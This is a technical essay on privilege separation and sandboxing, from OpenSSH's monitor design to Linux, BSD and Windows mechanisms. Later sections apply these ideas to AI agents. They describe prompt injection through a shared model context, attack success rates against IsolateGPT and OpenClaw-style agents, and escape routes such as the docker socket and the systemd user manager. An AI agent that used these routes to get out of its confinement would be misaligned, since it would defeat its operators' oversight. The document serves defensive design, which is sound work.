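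OpenSSH's developers removed the shared-memory allocator in 2016. According to MIT, the code was complex and had bugs of its own, and compression before login had turned out to be undesirable for cryptographic reasons. The server stopped compressing data before login, which eliminated the state that had been hardest to move.

### How much the division protected

The split changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines, or 2%, and added about 3,000 new ones. Including third-party libraries, Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code (68%) that ran on the worker's side and 8,391 (32%) that ran on the privileged side. Almost half of the privileged lines belonged to OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, and 900 belonged to the monitor itself.

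They estimate from these figures that two-thirds of future bugs would not give an attacker extra privilege, though they acknowledge that this is rough and it assumes bugs are spread fairly evenly through the code. The worker receives raw network messages, while the monitor mostly receives short requests in a fixed format, so a bug in the worker is probably easier to exploit. If so, the division would contain more than two-thirds of exploitable bugs. But one exploitable bug in the remaining third of the code would still give an attacker root access.

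Their stronger evidence comes from five flaws that attackers could have used to become root on the undivided server. Three needed no login: an integer overflow in code that processed packets, a memory error in zlib, and a bug in challenge-response login. The other two, in the code for channels and for passing Kerberos login tickets, required a valid account. By their analysis, an attacker who exploits one of the first three flaws on the divided server controls only a worker in an empty directory, and one who exploits either of the others gains only the rights that the user already has. The developers built the division before the challenge-response and Kerberos bugs were discovered, so they could not have designed it around those bugs. The zlib error was outside OpenSSH, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code would not have found it.

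The division had almost no effect on speed because large amounts of data never pass between worker and monitor. On a 1.13 GHz laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and a 10 MB uncompressed transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. The largest slowdown in any test was under 1%.

A compromised worker could still open network connections, which was a risk because some machines on a local network trust others based on their address. It could also use up memory and processor time, and send malformed requests to the monitor to look for a bug in it.

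### The 2024 flaw on the privileged side

In July 2024, the security company Qualys disclosed CVE-2024-6387, a flaw that let an attacker run code as root, without logging in, on Linux servers using glibc, the usual Linux C library. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) places the flaw in the server's privileged code, "which is not sandboxed and runs with full privileges". Dividing the program could not contain the attack, because the attacker did not have to get past the worker's restrictions.

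The flaw was in the code that runs when a login times out. A client has two minutes by default to log in, after which a timer interrupts the server, whatever it is doing, and runs this code to log the event. On the affected systems, the code could allocate and release memory while the interrupted code was halfway through doing the same. An attacker who got the timing right could use the resulting memory corruption to take control of the process. On a 32-bit version of Debian 12, Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to hit the right moment, which took three to four hours. Gaining root took six to eight hours on average, because the attack also depended on guessing a memory address, and the guess was right only half the time.

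OpenSSH had fixed a flaw of this kind in 2006. A change to the logging code in October 2020 accidentally removed the safeguard, leaving versions from 8.5p1 onward vulnerable until 9.8p1 restored it. Qualys nevertheless calls OpenSSH's layered design a model and the bug one slip in an otherwise nearly flawless implementation.

The table of permitted requests gave no protection here, because the attacker only had to begin an ordinary login and let it time out. The privileged process is also more exposed than the table suggests, because when a client offers a public key, the worker parses it and passes it on, and the privileged process parses it again. Someone reviewing a similar design should therefore check timers, logging, clean-up code and any parsing that both sides perform, as well as the request handlers.

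While reviewing Qualys' findings, the security researcher Solar Designer (2024) found a very similar flaw in the worker. In OpenSSH 8.7 and 8.8, the timer could also interrupt the worker and run a clean-up function. OpenSSH's own version of that function appeared safe in practice, but Red Hat had added unsafe audit code to it, which shipped in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. The first flaw led to root, but Solar Designer judged the immediate impact of the second, CVE-2024-6409, to be lower because the worker has reduced privileges. Nobody had tried to exploit the second flaw when he announced it, so this comparison is based on the program's design.

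### Further divisions since 2024

OpenSSH 9.8 split the server into two programs, a listener that accepts connections and `sshd-session`, which handles a single connection. The listener became much smaller because it no longer had to support the SSH protocol, according to the release notes as reproduced by FreeBSD. The developers also removed the last ways to turn off privilege separation.

OpenSSH 10.0, released in April 2025, moved the login code into a separate program, `sshd-auth`. The earlier worker began as a copy of the privileged process, including its memory, so it had to destroy its copy of the host keys before it was safe to expose. According to OpenSSH, the code that strangers can attack before login now shares no address space with the code for the rest of the connection. The login code also leaves memory once the user has logged in.

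More processes meant more data passing between them. OpenSSH 10.4 (OpenSSH, 2026), released in July 2026, introduced stricter encoding and checking of the connection state that the subprocesses pass to one another. Provos and colleagues had found the same kind of state awkward to export. The developers also rewrote much of the configuration code so that settings would pass between processes more exactly. On Linux, the server now stops if it cannot turn on the worker's system-call filter. Previously, it logged the error and continued.

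The next version, OpenSSH 10.5, released in August 2026, repaired some option names that the rewriting had broken and limited one use of the host keys (OpenSSH, 2026). A client can ask a server to prove that it holds each of its host keys, and each key may now sign at most once in answer to such a request. The limit does not cover other signatures, such as those for key exchange. The server also now checks whether it allows a type of public key before parsing the key, so people who have not logged in can no longer reach some of the parsing code.

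By then, the developers had received many security reports from people using AI models, and different researchers had independently found the same bugs. The developers concluded that attackers could probably find them too, and began releasing fixes more often.

### Separating the tools of an AI agent

An AI agent's model works from a context, the text that holds the user's request, the agent's instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. Running the agent's tools in separate processes does not divide this context. Suppose one tool reads email and another reads private files, each in its own process. If both send their results to the same context, an instruction hidden in an email can lead the model to fetch a private file, even though neither process can access the other's memory.

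Many agents lack even the process boundary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines agents modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can use its owner's files, shell, email and calendar. In many of them, the model loop, tools, stored memory and file access all share one trust domain. Any rules are either checks in the same program or instructions the model is supposed to follow.

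*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) divides both the processes and the context. Each third-party app runs in a process called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. System-call filters and resource limits restrict each spoke, which can send network requests only to its app's own domain. A central process called the hub receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the data it needs.

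Spokes cannot contact one another directly. If an email app needs a file from a cloud-drive app, the exchange goes like this:

1. The email spoke asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file, without knowing which app provides it.
2. The hub replies with the format for the request and for the answer.
3. The email spoke sends a request in that format, and the hub passes it on if the user agrees.
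4. The cloud-drive spoke checks the format, does the work and returns an answer, which also needs the user's agreement.

Ordinary code handles these messages at both ends, so a model cannot send anything directly to another model. Dates, numbers and web addresses are easy to check automatically, but free text is not, so the design depends on the user to check it.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or to steal data. Against a version without isolation, 20.2% succeeded, and many of the others failed because the model, GPT-4, refused to cooperate. With isolation, 7.6% of the attacks led to a request for the user's permission, each with a warning. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many people would grant permission despite the warning, and in their instructions for reproducing the case studies, they assume that users refuse. Users can also grant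 some permissions permanently, but never for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

In the tests that used apps, the isolated version was correct as often as the non-isolated one, but it was slower. Queries that used several apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30, mostly because each spoke made its own plan with its own model. Queries without apps took 21 seconds instead of 20. In a sample of queries, the isolated version cost 1.85 times as much to run. OpenSSH's worker needs only a few short answers from its monitor, but each spoke repeats some of the system's most demanding computation.

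IsolateGPT does not separate the parts of a single app. An email app, for example, uses one model context to read messages from strangers, search the mailbox and send replies. Wu and colleagues do not try to prevent attacks within an app, only to stop them from spreading. Information from different apps also comes together in the hub, which records the user's interactions with every app and uses a model to summarise them and to plan. An app can repeat an attacker's text in its answer to the user, and the hub, which Wu and colleagues treat as trustworthy, would then store that text in the memory that its plans and warnings depend on.

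### What four agent systems leave joined

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents with 16 attacks, some launched through a malicious skill (an add-on that gives an agent new instructions or tools) and others by a person with permission to message the agent. They mostly kept the recommended settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. The last column leaves out attacks that did not apply to an agent, for example because the agent lacked the targeted feature.

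| Agent | What it separates | What stays joined | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Nothing, unless the user turns on a sandbox | Model loop, tools, host files, all users' sessions | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Tools that it calls directly, which run in WebAssembly with access to the workspace | Model context, users' sessions, tools on MCP servers | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot, with its optional sandbox on | Credentials and configuration on the host | Model context, skills, users' sessions | 7 of 15 |
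| NemoClaw | The whole agent from the host, with a filter on its network traffic | Everything inside the container, including skills and users' sessions | 11 of 16 |

The totals are a poor way to rank the agents, because the attacks differ in seriousness and an agent with fewer features offers fewer targets. The pattern of failures is more informative. NemoClaw, made by Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container. The container stopped attempts to alter the agent's program, change its configuration and steal credentials from the host. All five attacks between users or between skills still succeeded, because a boundary around the whole agent doesn't separate the users or skills inside it.

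Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret and another user got it by asking. In the other, an attacker got the agent to send a message to someone outside the conversation. Giving each user a separate process and session store, one of the oldest ways to divide a program, would address the first attack. Addressing the second requires limits on whom the agent may contact.

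These results came from Qwen3.5-122B, and other models behaved differently. With GPT-5.5 and the same prompts, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 5, while those on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. The IronClaw attack that no longer worked was the theft of another user's secret. The agent still looked up the secret, but GPT-5.5 redacted parts of it in the reply. IronClaw did not isolate one user's session from another, so the outcome depended on how the model worded its reply.

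Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data it needs, and labelling text with its origin. None of the four agents does this. Within each agent, the tools share one context, so one tool's output can affect how the agent uses the next, even where a sandbox confines each tool's process.

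## Removing rights from each subprocess

A new subprocess normally inherits its parent's account, open descriptors and environment, so splitting a program into subprocesses does little to limit an attacker until each one loses the rights it does not need.

### The order of the steps

On a Unix-like system, the steps usually go in this order:

1. Open the files, devices and sockets that the process will need.
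2. Close every inherited descriptor that it will not need.
3. Clear secrets from the environment, and start the process as a new program so that it never receives them.
4. Switch to an account that has no other use.
5. Forbid the process to regain rights by running a more privileged program.
6. Restrict its files, network access and system calls.
7. Let it read untrusted data.

The order of the steps matters because the early ones use rights that the later ones take away. *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD* gives the example of `ping`, which tests whether another machine responds. Ping needs a raw socket, a type of network connection that only root may open. It once read its command-line options while still running as root, so a bug in that code could have let any local user become root. Theo de Raadt moved the opening of the socket to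 the start of the program and made ping drop root's rights immediately afterwards. Ping can still use the open socket, but a bug in the option code no longer gives a local user any new rights. Some 20 years later, the developers noticed that ping still had root's rights after this step when root ran it, so it now switches to a dedicated account.

A process switching from root to another account changes its root directory before giving up its user ID, as OpenSSH's worker does, and must also set its list of groups first. It must then replace its real, effective and saved user IDs. A process that replaced only the effective ID could use the saved one to become root again.

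Step 1 works because a process can keep using an open descriptor after it loses the right to open the file, but this also means that any descriptor left open by mistake survives the later steps. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson et al., 2010) examines `dhclient`, the FreeBSD program that obtains a network address for the machine. Its developers had already moved the risky work into an unprivileged process with no access to directories, but that process still held descriptors that let it send arbitrary messages to the system log, alter the database of address leases and use a raw socket.

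Starting a subprocess as a new program also gives it a fresh memory layout. A plain copy of the parent has the same layout and the same secret values guarding its stack, so information leaked from one process could help an attacker take over the other. OpenBSD's network daemons used to create their children as plain copies, but now start each one as a new program.

In step 6, the system-call filter should come last, since it may block the calls that set up the other limits.

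### Limits that pass to every descendant

An attacker can get around a limit on one process if they can start a child without it, so the kernel has to apply the limit to every descendant and refuse all requests to lift it. Seccomp, Landlock and Capsicum, the main tools on Linux and FreeBSD, all work this way.

Setuid programs run with the rights of their owner, often root, no matter who starts them. Linux's `no_new_privs` setting stops a process and its descendants from gaining rights by running such a program. Unprivileged processes must turn it on before they can use Landlock. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, warns that leaving it off is risky even for an administrator's process. A setuid program started inside the sandbox would have elevated rights but also restrictions that its developers did not expect, which could make it a confused deputy. It might, for example, fail to read its own configuration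 and fall back on an unsafe default.

By default, Landlock restricts only the thread that asks for it and that thread's later children. Other threads in the process remain unrestricted and share the same memory, so an attacker who controls the restricted thread could make one of them perform the forbidden actions. A program can avoid this by applying its limits before it starts other threads. Since version 8 of its interface, Landlock can also restrict all threads in a process at once.

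### Capsicum on FreeBSD

Capsicum builds on the similarity between file descriptors and capabilities. A process calls `cap_enter` to enter capability mode, which it and its descendants can never leave. From then on, it cannot use any system-wide name, such as a file path, a process ID or a network address, to reach a new resource. It can use only the descriptors it already holds, those that other processes send it, and new ones derived from them.

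A directory descriptor gives access to the files beneath that directory. A process that holds one for `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` there, but not `/etc/passwd` or `../etc/passwd`. Watson and colleagues rejected every path containing `..` because two cooperating sandboxes might otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and escape.

Capsicum can also limit what a process can do with a descriptor. On an ordinary Unix system, a process with a read-only descriptor may still be able to change the file's permissions. Capsicum attaches a set of rights, chosen from about 60, to the descriptor, and any copy the process makes can have only the same rights or fewer.

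How much work it takes to adopt Capsicum depends on how a program is already organised. Tcpdump, which captures and displays network traffic, opens its resources first and then processes packets in a loop. Watson and colleagues changed about ten lines in total, adding two to enter capability mode before the loop and a few more to stop the process from reading the user's keystrokes through the terminal. The change broke host name lookups, because the system library did not try to read its settings until the first lookup, after the process had lost access to files. They fixed this by sending lookups to a local daemon. Many libraries delay work in this way, so a developer has to trace a program in real use to find what it needs.

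The compression program gzip was harder to adapt because it was a single process with no internal division. Watson and colleagues moved three compression and decompression functions into a sandbox that receives one descriptor for input and one for output. This added 409 lines, or about 16%, to the code. They initially forgot to pass the compression level to the sandbox, so the new version used the wrong algorithm and seemed faster than the original. The corrected version took 2.37 milliseconds longer to start than the original, whatever the file size. For files of about 512 KB, the two versions' running times were within 5% of each other.

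Chromium needed about 100 lines, out of 4.3 million, because its developers had already divided it into processes. Watson and colleagues compared this with five other ways of sandboxing Chromium at the time:

| Mechanism | Lines of code or policy | Weakness they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access lists | 22,350 | No control over network connections or some USB sticks |
| Linux, changed root directory | 605 | Network unrestricted; needs a setuid-root program |
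| Mac OS X Seatbelt | 560 | Broad rights; policy kept apart from the code |
| Linux SELinux | 200 | One set of rights for all sandboxes, including reading all of `/etc` |
| Linux seccomp, original form | 11,301 | Sandbox could read any file |
| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | None listed |

These figures come from Capsicum's designers and describe Chromium in 2010; its Linux sandbox has since changed. They measure the size of the sandbox code, which is only loosely related to its strength. But the largest entries included code in which a mistake could have opened a way out of the sandbox. Most of the Windows code forwarded blocked requests to a trusted process, which then had to filter them, and the seccomp version included over a thousand lines of hand-written assembly language.

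### Pledge and unveil on OpenBSD

With OpenBSD's `pledge`, a program declares which broad kinds of operation it will still need, such as using open descriptors, reading files or connecting to the network. If it then attempts anything else, the kernel kills it. An attacker controlling the process therefore can't try again after one forbidden operation, but the kernel will also kill a legitimate program that attempts an operation its developer forgot to declare.

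A program can narrow its promises as it goes. The `file` command, which identifies a file's type from its contents, does this in two processes:

| Process and moment | Remaining promises, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Original process, at the start | Use open descriptors, read files, send and receive descriptors, look up and change account, start a copy of itself |
| Parent, after starting the child | Use open descriptors, read files, send descriptors |
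| Child, while setting up | Use open descriptors, receive descriptors, look up and change account |
| Child, before examining a file | Use open descriptors, receive descriptors |

The parent opens files without looking at their contents and sends them to the child, which examines the contents but cannot open anything itself. An attacker who takes over the child with a malicious file can read the files that the parent sends and lie about their types. The parent could still read the user's private keys, but neither process can connect to the internet or open a file for writing.

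Pledge replaced systrace, which filtered individual system calls and their arguments. Systrace was hard to use because application developers work with library functions and often do not know which system calls those functions make. Its policies were also kept outside the program, so a process kept all the rights it had needed to start up. In OpenBSD's base system, only the SSH server used systrace for any length of time, whereas nearly every program used pledge within a year of its arrival.

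This simplicity makes control coarse. A process that promises to write files may write to any file its account can. OpenBSD's `unveil` hides the whole file system except for paths the program names, each with its own permissions. Each tool can also restrict a process where the other cannot. For example, the privileged process in OpenBSD's `dhcpleased` cannot use pledge, because no promise covers opening and configuring the device it needs for new network interfaces. Instead, it uses `unveil` to limit its access to its configuration file, that device and its stored leases. A last call to `unveil` locks the list of paths, so an attacker who reaches this process cannot add the user's keys to the list.

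In *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* (2017), Anderson considered pledge a way to catch unskilled attackers but too weak a basis for a security policy. His most serious objection was that a pledged process allowed to start other programs could escape its limits, because the new program started without them. Anderson also helped design Capsicum, and he wrote before unveil existed. His objection matters for a shell or a coding agent, but not for the child process in `file`, which cannot start programs. Anyone sandboxing a shell or coding agent on OpenBSD should therefore test which limits a newly started program has.

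### Seccomp and Landlock on Linux

On Linux, seccomp restricts which system calls a process may make, and Landlock restricts which files, ports and other processes those calls may act on.

The original seccomp of 2005 allowed only four system calls, which let a process read and write files that were already open, return from signals and exit. Few programs could work under those limits. Modern seccomp runs a filter supplied by the program, which makes it more flexible but easier to get wrong. Anderson's example is a filter that blocks `open` but allows `openat`, which can open the same files.

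Seccomp is a poor tool for deciding which files a process may open. The process passes a file name as the address of text in its memory, and the filter can read only the address. Even a checker that could read the text would face a check-to-use race, in which a value changes after the check but before the kernel uses it. Another thread could then overwrite the name, or redirect a symbolic link along the path so that the approved name leads to a different file.

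Landlock avoids this race because the kernel applies its rules while it looks up the file. A program lists the kinds of action to control, and Landlock denies all of them except where a rule permits them. A ruleset might control reading, writing and TCP connections, then permit reading under `/usr` and connections to port 53. Actions missing from the list stay allowed, so a program can still delete files if its list omits deletion. A process can add more rulesets later, up to 16, and an action must satisfy all of them.

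Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, and by October 2026 its documentation described version 12 of its interface. Linux 6.12 added control of signals and abstract sockets, according to Landlock's newsletter. The later additions appear in *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, the June 2026 edition of Salaün's *Landlock* for Linux 7.2, and *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*.

| Interface version | Linux version | What it added |
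|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.12 | Limits on signals and on abstract local sockets |
| 9 | 7.1 | Limits on local sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | 7.2 | Limits on UDP ports |
| 11 | 7.3 | An option to set `no_new_privs` together with the ruleset |

Landlock's limits on local sockets close routes that an inventory often reveals. Before Linux 7.1, Landlock could stop a process from reading the files in a directory, but not from connecting to a socket there. A sandboxed agent running under an account in the `docker` group could therefore still use `/var/run/docker.sock` to take control of the machine. The rule added in 7.1 blocks connections to servers outside the sandbox unless the program has allowed the socket's path.

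Landlock can limit a process to signaling, or connecting through abstract sockets to, processes in its own sandbox or in one nested inside it. It permits no exceptions to this limit, but an abstract socket connected before the limit applies keeps working, so a parent can set up one connection first and leave the child with only that one. Landlock also always prevents a sandboxed process from attaching to processes outside its sandbox as a debugger would.

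Version 12 of Landlock adds rules for the Linux feature called capabilities and for namespaces, which cover resources besides the network. An unprivileged process can create a user namespace and receive all the administrator's powers inside it, which exposes more kernel code to attack, and `no_new_privs` does not prevent this. Salaün was still presenting these rules for review in July 2026, in *Landlock: Namespace and capability control*, so many machines will lack them.

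Landlock also cannot yet restrict changes to a file's permissions or owner, so a compromised process might make the user's private key readable by other accounts. A seccomp filter can entirely block the system calls that make these changes. Landlock's network rules specify ports but not hosts, so a process allowed to connect to port 443 can contact any server listening on that port.

Salaün advises programs to check the version and apply whatever limits the kernel supports. This makes sense for an image viewer, which would otherwise have no sandbox on older systems. But it is dangerous when someone relies on a particular limit, because the program may start without it. A coding agent that depends on the rule for local sockets should refuse to run on a kernel that lacks it.

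### Sandlock's division between kernel and supervisor

Some rules depend on what a process does while it runs. A coding agent may need the network to install packages but not to run the tests afterwards, and nobody knows in advance which commands the model will choose. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that leaves fixed rules to the kernel and sends the remaining decisions to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The sandbox needs no administrator rights.

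| Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Folders the process may read or write | Landlock |
| TCP ports, when no rule names a host | Landlock |
| Signals and abstract sockets | Landlock |
| System calls to block in every case | Seccomp |
| Connections to named hosts | Supervisor |
| Starting a program, when the decision depends on its arguments | Supervisor |
| Memory use and number of processes | Supervisor |
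| File changes to hold back until the agent's software accepts them | Supervisor |

When a process makes a call that the supervisor handles, seccomp pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. Simply reading the arguments and telling the kernel to continue would create a check-to-use race, because the kernel would read them again from the process's memory. For a network connection, Sandlock avoids the second reading:

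1. The supervisor copies the destination address from the process's memory once.
2. It checks the copy against the list of permitted hosts.
3. It obtains a duplicate of the process's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address.
4. It returns the result, and the kernel never carries out the original call.

Another thread can still change the original address, but the change has no effect.

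This method does not work for starting a program, because the new program has to replace the process that made the call. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could alter the arguments, then reads the arguments and lets the kernel continue. If freezing fails, it refuses the call. Freezing uses the same mechanism as debugging, so a strict Yama setting can stop programs from starting when a policy depends on this check. Sandlock leaves decisions about file paths to Landlock.

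Wang and Zheng warn that checking a program's arguments does not contain an attacker, who could copy `curl` under another name or write a replacement. They use the check to detect when the agent moves to a new phase of its work. When the agent starts its tests, for example, the supervisor can withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

Sandlock can also give different limits to programs joined in a pipeline. In one example, a program that is allowed to read a private data folder passes text to another that is not. An attacker who controls the second program sees only the text it receives. The limits do not stop a compromised program from sending misleading data to the next one.

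Start-up time matters because a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng give these approximate times:

| Tool | Type | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Process sandbox | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | Process sandbox | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | Container with its own kernel in software | 200 ms |
| Docker without root | Container | 300 ms |

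The paper describes a benchmark only for Sandlock and for Docker running as root, so the other times are less reliable. In that benchmark, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. The supervisor also slows network messages. A small exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which hardly matters for a request to a language model that takes at least a tenth of a second.

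Ten simple tests of Sandlock's limits gave the expected results, but Wang and Zheng do not report a serious attempt to break out. An attacker could also target the supervisor, which reads data from the sandboxed process and runs with the developer's ordinary rights. In the worst case, any sandboxed command could therefore use those rights. The supervisor's memory limits are weaker than the kernel's, and Wang and Zheng suggest using the kernel's if the code may be hostile.

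### The Codex sandbox on Windows

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets its commands read files almost anywhere, but by default they can write only in the workspace and cannot use the network. Its developers could enforce this with existing tools on macOS and Linux, but on Windows they had to combine several features. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first version of the Windows sandbox that needed no administrator rights and a second that does.

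Windows gives every user, group and login session a security identifier, or SID. Each file has an access list that states which SIDs may use it, and each process has a token that records its own SIDs. Codex starts commands with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every attempt to write twice. The user must have permission to write, and so must at least one SID on a separate restricted list. Codex puts three SIDs on that list: Everyone, the current login session, and a new one called `sandbox-write`. If A(s, f) means that SID s may write to file f, then a command can write to f only when

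A(user, f) and [A(Everyone, f) or A(session, f) or A(sandbox-write, f)]

Codex gives `sandbox-write` access to the workspace, except for a few folders such as `.git`. A command that tries to change a file in the user's Documents folder passes the first check, because the user may write there, but normally fails the second. If the Everyone group can write to a folder, both checks pass. OpenAI's *Windows* documentation says that Codex may warn about such folders, which the sandbox cannot fully protect. The second check applies only to writing, so commands can read whatever the user can.

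The first version tried to block network access through environment variables. It set the standard proxy variables to an address where nothing was listening, configured Git to run a command that always failed in place of SSH, and put dummy SSH programs ahead of the real ones in the search path. This stopped many ordinary tools from connecting, but programs could ignore the settings. A malicious program could open a socket directly, and so could a harmless one whose developers had never added proxy support. Since commands could read the user's private keys, a malicious program could also have sent them to an attacker.

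OpenAI created two local accounts for sandboxed commands so that Windows Firewall could identify the commands and block their connections regardless of what they do. The firewall cannot match a SID on a token's restricted list. A rule for the user's account would have blocked connections from all of the user's programs, and a rule for `python.exe` would also have blocked Python outside the sandbox. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from `CodexSandboxOffline` but does not restrict `CodexSandboxOnline`, so Codex can choose the account according to whether a command may use the network.

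Creating accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, but only during setup. A separate program does this work, encrypts the new accounts' passwords, and stores them where the sandbox accounts cannot read them. Codex itself runs as an ordinary user. If it kept administrator rights, an attacker who took it over through a command's output would control the whole machine.

On Windows, Codex could not reliably start a restricted command directly under another account, so it starts a small runner under the sandbox account. The runner creates the restricted token and launches the command. Every process the command starts has the same limits.

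Windows does not normally let one user read another's profile folder, so the new accounts could also have protected the user's private files. OpenAI chose instead to have the setup program grant the sandbox accounts read access to the user's profile, because developer tools expect to find settings there. An offline command can therefore read a private key but cannot itself send it over the network. Approving network access for a command lets it do both, which exposes far more than the workspace.

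On company computers that block the administrator setup, Codex can fall back to the first version, which has weaker network limits. OpenAI describes this as useful, but anyone judging an installation needs to check which version is running.

### The case against AppContainer

Windows has a sandbox called AppContainer, which gives an app access only to the resources it declares. Wiesen considers its isolation strong but rejects it for Codex because it suits apps whose needs are known in advance, while a coding agent runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs the model calls.

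The objection holds for the choice of programs. Nobody can list every file that an unknown build tool will read, and users are more likely to turn the sandbox off if a tool fails halfway through a task. But Wiesen gives no figures for how many common tools fail in an AppContainer.

The agent's needs are also more predictable than its commands. Codex's policy, which allows writing in the workspace and blocks network access, is set before the model chooses anything. The main uncertainty is what the agent will need to read, so OpenAI allows almost all reads. Wang and Zheng instead block the home directory by default, although they too assume that nobody can know an agent's commands in advance. After granting access to temporary folders, they ran unmodified Python, Node, make and pytest in Sandlock. This small sample suggests that an agent can do a good deal of work without being able to read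 the user's private keys.

AppContainer could still suit parts of an agent. A developer can state in advance what a helper needs if it only downloads packages or only pushes commits to a repository. Wiesen's objection applies to the process that runs arbitrary commands.

### When to use a virtual machine

All the process sandboxes and containers described here except gVisor share the machine's kernel with the code they confine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. GVisor is an intermediate option that handles system calls in a separate program before they reach the real kernel, but some build tools run slowly or fail under it.

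Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend small virtual machines when hostile code from different customers runs on one computer. A virtual machine is also worthwhile when the untrusted code needs administrator rights, or needs so many system calls that a filter would block few of them. The value of everything else on the machine matters too, because an attacker who wouldn't use a kernel flaw to get one person's photos may use it against a server that signs software updates.

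The benefit depends on what the virtual machine contains. In the earlier example of a coding agent, an attacker who controlled the command runner and the kernel could reach all ten resources. If the developer puts only the command runner in a virtual machine and shares only the workspace with it, a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel exposes nothing beyond the workspace, which the runner can already reach. If all four of the agent's processes share the virtual machine, the same flaw exposes the five resources they hold between them.

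Virtual machines can be awkward on a developer's own computer. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, which runs a temporary Windows desktop in a virtual machine, but Codex has to work on the user's real project with the user's installed tools. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable on the Home edition of Windows. Sharing the project folder solves part of the problem, but a process in the virtual machine could still alter build scripts that later run outside it.

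Startup time is less of an obstacle if the agent keeps one virtual machine for a whole session. At 100 milliseconds per start, a new virtual machine for each of sixty commands would add about 6 seconds in total, while a single one adds only 100 milliseconds. The commands then share a kernel, so each still needs its own process limits inside the virtual machine to keep a malicious package installer away from the secrets that a later command uses.

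## Letting processes communicate only through channels they were given

A process that can't open files or use the network can still do harm by sending requests to a program that can. On many Linux systems, systemd runs a per-user manager that starts programs on request. If a sandboxed process sends the request, the new program starts as a child of the manager rather than of the sandboxed process, so it has the user's ordinary rights and none of the sandbox's limits. In December 2025, a participant on the mailing list of Spectrum OS, a security-focused operating system, called this the simplest escape on machines that use systemd.

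Sandboxes for AI agents have had this gap too. Before version 0.55.0, the policies of a sandbox called nono left local sockets reachable, so an agent could have the manager act for it outside the sandbox, according to *CVE-2026-47128 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47128* (2026) identifies coding agents with permission to run shell commands as at risk.

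The sandboxed process can do this with only the address of the manager's socket and no credential. Finding a service by name is therefore another form of ambient authority, like opening a file by name. A designer can restrict which names each process can look up, or remove the lookup and give each process only the connections it needs.

### Filtering a shared directory of names

Programs on a Linux desktop find one another through D-Bus. A service registers a name, such as `org.freedesktop.Notifications`, and other programs address messages to that name without knowing which process is behind it, so programs developed independently can work together. But a program with an unrestricted connection can send requests to every service in the user's session. D-Bus's developers write in *Containers (#171): Work out what to do about unrestricted connections* that it could also eavesdrop.

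Flatpak puts a filter between each app and the bus. According to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, an app can by default talk only to the bus itself, to names based on its own ID, and to names that begin with `org.freedesktop.portal`. Those last names belong to portals, which open files, print or take screenshots for sandboxed apps, often after asking the user. An app's developer can request access to more names.

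Permission to talk to one name can give an app more access than the person granting it expects. An app that shows an icon in the desktop's status area needs permission to talk to `org.kde.StatusNotifierWatcher`. On GNOME, an extension provides this service over a connection that it shares with GNOME Shell, the program that draws the desktop. *appindicator vulnerability* (Kimiblock's blog, 2026) points out that Flatpak's permission allows any request to the connection behind that name. The app can therefore also send requests to GNOME Shell's other objects, and only GNOME Shell's own checks can stop them. The filter program can restrict individual requests, but Flatpak does not appear to offer developers that option.

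Other names are dangerous by design. GNOME Builder, a programming tool, is allowed to talk to a Flatpak service that runs commands outside the sandbox. GNOME's *flatpak* proposes warning users about such apps, but notes that other services might give equivalent access without anyone knowing. A reply in *DBus filtering* explains that the filter also has a hard-coded exception for the portal prefix, so every Flatpak app can immediately reach any new service that registers a name with that prefix.

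Android keeps its rules in one central policy, which lets nearly every process open Binder, the kernel mechanism that processes use to communicate. A process called `servicemanager` keeps a directory of services. It gives a client a reference that the client then uses to communicate with the service directly. According to the policy, `servicemanager` only passes on references that other processes created. SELinux, a kernel feature that labels every process and resource, uses those labels to control which processes may find which services. Android requires the policy to allow every access explicitly, so a new service starts out unreachable.

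However, most apps that a user installs have the same label, so they can find the same services. Each service therefore has to check for itself which app is calling and what that app may do.

macOS works similarly. Its first process, `launchd`, keeps the directory of service names, and each confined app's sandbox profile lists the names the app may look up.

### Handing over connections one at a time

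The alternative is to start a process with no directory. It has one or two connections from its parent and can get others only through those. To find out what the process can contact, a reviewer lists the connections it holds and which others each one can provide. The reviewer doesn't need to search the whole system for services that would answer the process.

| System | Who grants access | How a service knows its caller | Who can reach a new service by default |
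|---|---|---|---|
| D-Bus with Flatpak's filter | The app's developer, in a list that the user can change | The bus marks each message with the sender's connection | Unfiltered programs, and any app whose permitted names cover it |
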